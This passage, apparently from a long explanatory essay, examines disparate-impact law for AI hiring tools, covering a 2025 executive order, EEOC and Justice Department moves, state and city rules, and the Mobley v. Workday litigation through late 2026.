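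A trade-off can also look larger under a better measure. Suppose a bus company lowers the pass mark on a test of how quickly drivers spot hazards, which raises the impact ratio from 0.6 to 0.9. Supervisors' ratings of new drivers hardly change, because supervisors rarely ride the buses, but collisions rise from four to six per million kilometers. The ratings are convenient to use but don't reflect the loss of safety, and the company would have good reason to keep the higher mark.

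Real models fall short of the best possible rule, so it is sometimes possible to improve on both counts, as Isley and colleagues did with their expert criteria and Hattrup and colleagues did in their simulation. These results don't show that an employer can do the same for its own jobs, but the employer should check before claiming that it can't.

To make the comparison fair, the employer needs a measure of good work that neither model learned from, and it should choose that measure before seeing any results. It also needs enough hires to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose it hires 100 people under each target, and one group solves 74% of customers' problems on the first call while the other solves 73%. If individual results have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the one-point difference has a standard error of 1.7 points. To detect a true difference of that size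 reliably, the employer would need about 2,300 hires under each target. Most employers will never hire that many people, so a dispute over whether an alternative serves "as well" may depend on which side has the burden of proof.

### Does the law push employers toward quotas?

President Trump set out the main argument against disparate-impact liability in an executive order of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He argues that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race" and balance their workforces by race to avoid ruinous lawsuits. He also argues that it deters employers from using useful tests, which keeps applicants out of jobs that suit them, and that it violates the Constitution's promise of equal protection by treating people as members of groups.

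The incentive he describes is real, because an employer that selects every group at the same rate will probably never have to defend its criteria in court. Suppose a low impact ratio raises the yearly chance of a lawsuit from 1% to 10%, and a lawsuit costs $1 million even if the employer wins. The low ratio then adds an average of $90,000 a year to the employer's costs. The employer could avoid most of that by secretly lowering its standards for one group, but then someone from another group would lose a job because of their race.

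But the doctrine does not require equal rates. An employer can keep a job-related criterion if there is no equally good alternative, as the moving company could keep its 25-kilogram test. The order describes a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination, but omits that the applicant must identify a practice that caused the gap and that the employer can justify that practice. An employer that adopts a secret quota to avoid this legal risk takes on another, because a secret quota is intentional discrimination. It could instead spend the same $90,000 on checking whether its target is a good one.

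The harder disagreement is over employers that choose a target partly because it excludes fewer people from one group. Such an employer then applies the same rule to every applicant, and nobody's score changes with their race. But the employer considered race when it changed the target, and someone who would have passed under the old target may fail under the new one, so a critic can fairly call the change indirect racial balancing.

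The reply is convincing when the new target has its own justification. A call center that switches its target from supervisors' ratings to problems solved can explain the change to a rejected applicant without mentioning any group, but it can't do so if it tried 40 targets and kept the one with the best ratio. Deciding beforehand which targets fit its aim therefore also protects an employer against this criticism, though some constitutional doubts remain.

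Trump's order also overlaps with the doctrine it attacks. It calls for employers to hire on "merit and skill" using "bona fide job-oriented evaluations", and under disparate-impact law employers have to show that their evaluations are job-oriented. One of its last provisions tells officials to write guidance on equal access to jobs for people without a college education. A degree requirement is a neutral criterion that excludes capable people, and the order treats that as a reason to reconsider it. But the order rejects using racial and other group disparities to make employers justify such criteria.

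### What federal agencies have done since

The order directed all federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and to review their pending cases and existing settlements. The doctrine remains in Title VII, which a president cannot repeal by order, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has stopped investigating disparate impact. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected, citing the growing use of AI tools with "inherent biases" in employment decisions.

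The Office of Legal Counsel wrote its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's reading of the law at the request of the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas. The opinion also describes a narrower form of liability that the office would accept, which would change all three questions above.

According to Ogletree Deakins, the opinion treats practices such as aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements as "presumptively job-related". The applicant would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity, and could not rely on an unbalanced workforce or on conditions in society. The applicant would also have to identify an alternative that excludes fewer people and is equally effective for the employer's legitimate needs, including cost and ease of administration.

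These limits would protect an employer with a sound test from having to defend it repeatedly. Applied to AI, they would also make a bad target very hard to challenge. If courts extended the presumption to a screener's scores, the employer would not have to justify its target. The applicant would then have to propose a better one, but the employer holds the records needed to test it. If the court judged "equally effective" by the employer's existing target, no other target could do better, because of the inequality above. The employer could also object that counting solved problems would require a new phone system that costs too much.

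The opinion does not have the force of law or bind any court, and employers can still face disparate-impact claims under Title VII, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. The firm does expect defendants to use the opinion's arguments. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* describes the administration's position as requiring evidence of discriminatory intent, not only statistical disparities. An employer that followed that position could still lose to a private plaintiff if the judge disagreed with it.

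The plan to end employers' yearly workforce reports would also leave applicants with less evidence. The EEOC voted 2–1 to propose it on 21 July 2026, according to Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements*. The majority called the reports unnecessary for enforcing the law and possibly unconstitutional. Kotagal replied that investigations, employers' own checks and studies of test validity all use such data, according to Seyfarth. The vote only began the process, so the reporting requirement remained in force.

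### State and city rules

As federal enforcement has weakened, states and cities have become stricter. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, so they cannot escape responsibility by saying that the software made the choice.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation for each day. An audit of selection rates can reveal a disparity, but it can't show whether the employer needs its criterion or has a better one available. An employer could therefore comply with such a rule without examining what its tool selects for.

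Colorado will require employers to report workforce data to the state from 1 July 2027, even if the federal government stops collecting it, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*. Disparate-impact claims remain available under state law. Trump's order instructs the attorney general to look for grounds on which federal law might override such state rules, so some may be challenged in court.

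### Mobley v. Workday

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, rather than the employers that used its screening software, in a case that may do more than any other to settle how these questions apply to AI. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs at those employers since 2017 and been rejected every time.

Mobley said that Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. He argued that software could infer his race and age from these details, and that Workday's personality tests would screen out people with depression.

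Workday replied that it only sells software and is not an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that defense. The case was at an early stage, so she had to assume that Mobley's factual claims were true. Federal law defines an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a company becomes an agent when employers give it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries it out.

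She tested the point with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone from historically Black colleges. The employers do not know about the screening, so they have no intent to discriminate, and nobody would be liable if the vendor were not. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product plays no part in the decision. Her ruling does not settle the case of a general chatbot, which falls between the two. It can be used to evaluate applicants, but its developer may never have agreed to screen them for anyone.

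Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because knowing that a tool has a bad effect does not amount to intending it. She also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley found the jobs himself. But she let the disparate-impact claims proceed, partly because so many rejections across many industries made a common cause plausible.

That inference is reasonable for starting a case but too weak to decide one. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports, in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who said employers received more than 356 million applications through its system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, roughly one person in 3,000 would get no offer from 100 attempts,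 so among a million people who each applied 100 times, several hundred would have a record like Mobley's without any discrimination.

In May 2025, less than a month after Trump's order, Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she said the claim's critical issue was whether the company's system has a disparate impact on them. Three more plaintiffs later joined Mobley and added claims of sex discrimination.

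On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that claims under California's anti-discrimination law could also proceed. Workday had objected that this law does not protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. She answered that the plaintiffs are challenging conduct inside California, because they accuse Workday of running its screening from its headquarters there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Workday is also directly responsible for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers broke the law.

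In the same ruling, she let a claim proceed that the software screens people out through "proxy indicators" of illness, such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports.

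Workday says that its technology looks only at qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs cannot check those tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege covers the results because Workday's lawyers had curated the data. Companies have a fair interest in getting frank legal advice. But if they can keep bias test results private by involving lawyers in the testing, applicants will find it much harder to identify a less exclusionary alternative.

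In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which would define merit as resemblance to current employees. Workday disputes this. On 10 November it opposed certification and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings.

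Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of those 15,000 people. Two different companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up. This objection is statistically reasonable, because pooling results from different tools and jobs can hide a gap or create one. Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

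It also makes a weaker argument, that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That would happen if the features did nothing, but because most applications fail everywhere, it could also happen if the features did serious harm. It would be more useful to compare all the applicants at both kinds of employer and check whether older, Black, female or disabled people passed less often where the features were on.

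No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing over whether there is a disparity and what caused it, and have not reached the question of whether the screening is job-related. Lin will hear both sides on the class action and the age group on 9 March 2027.
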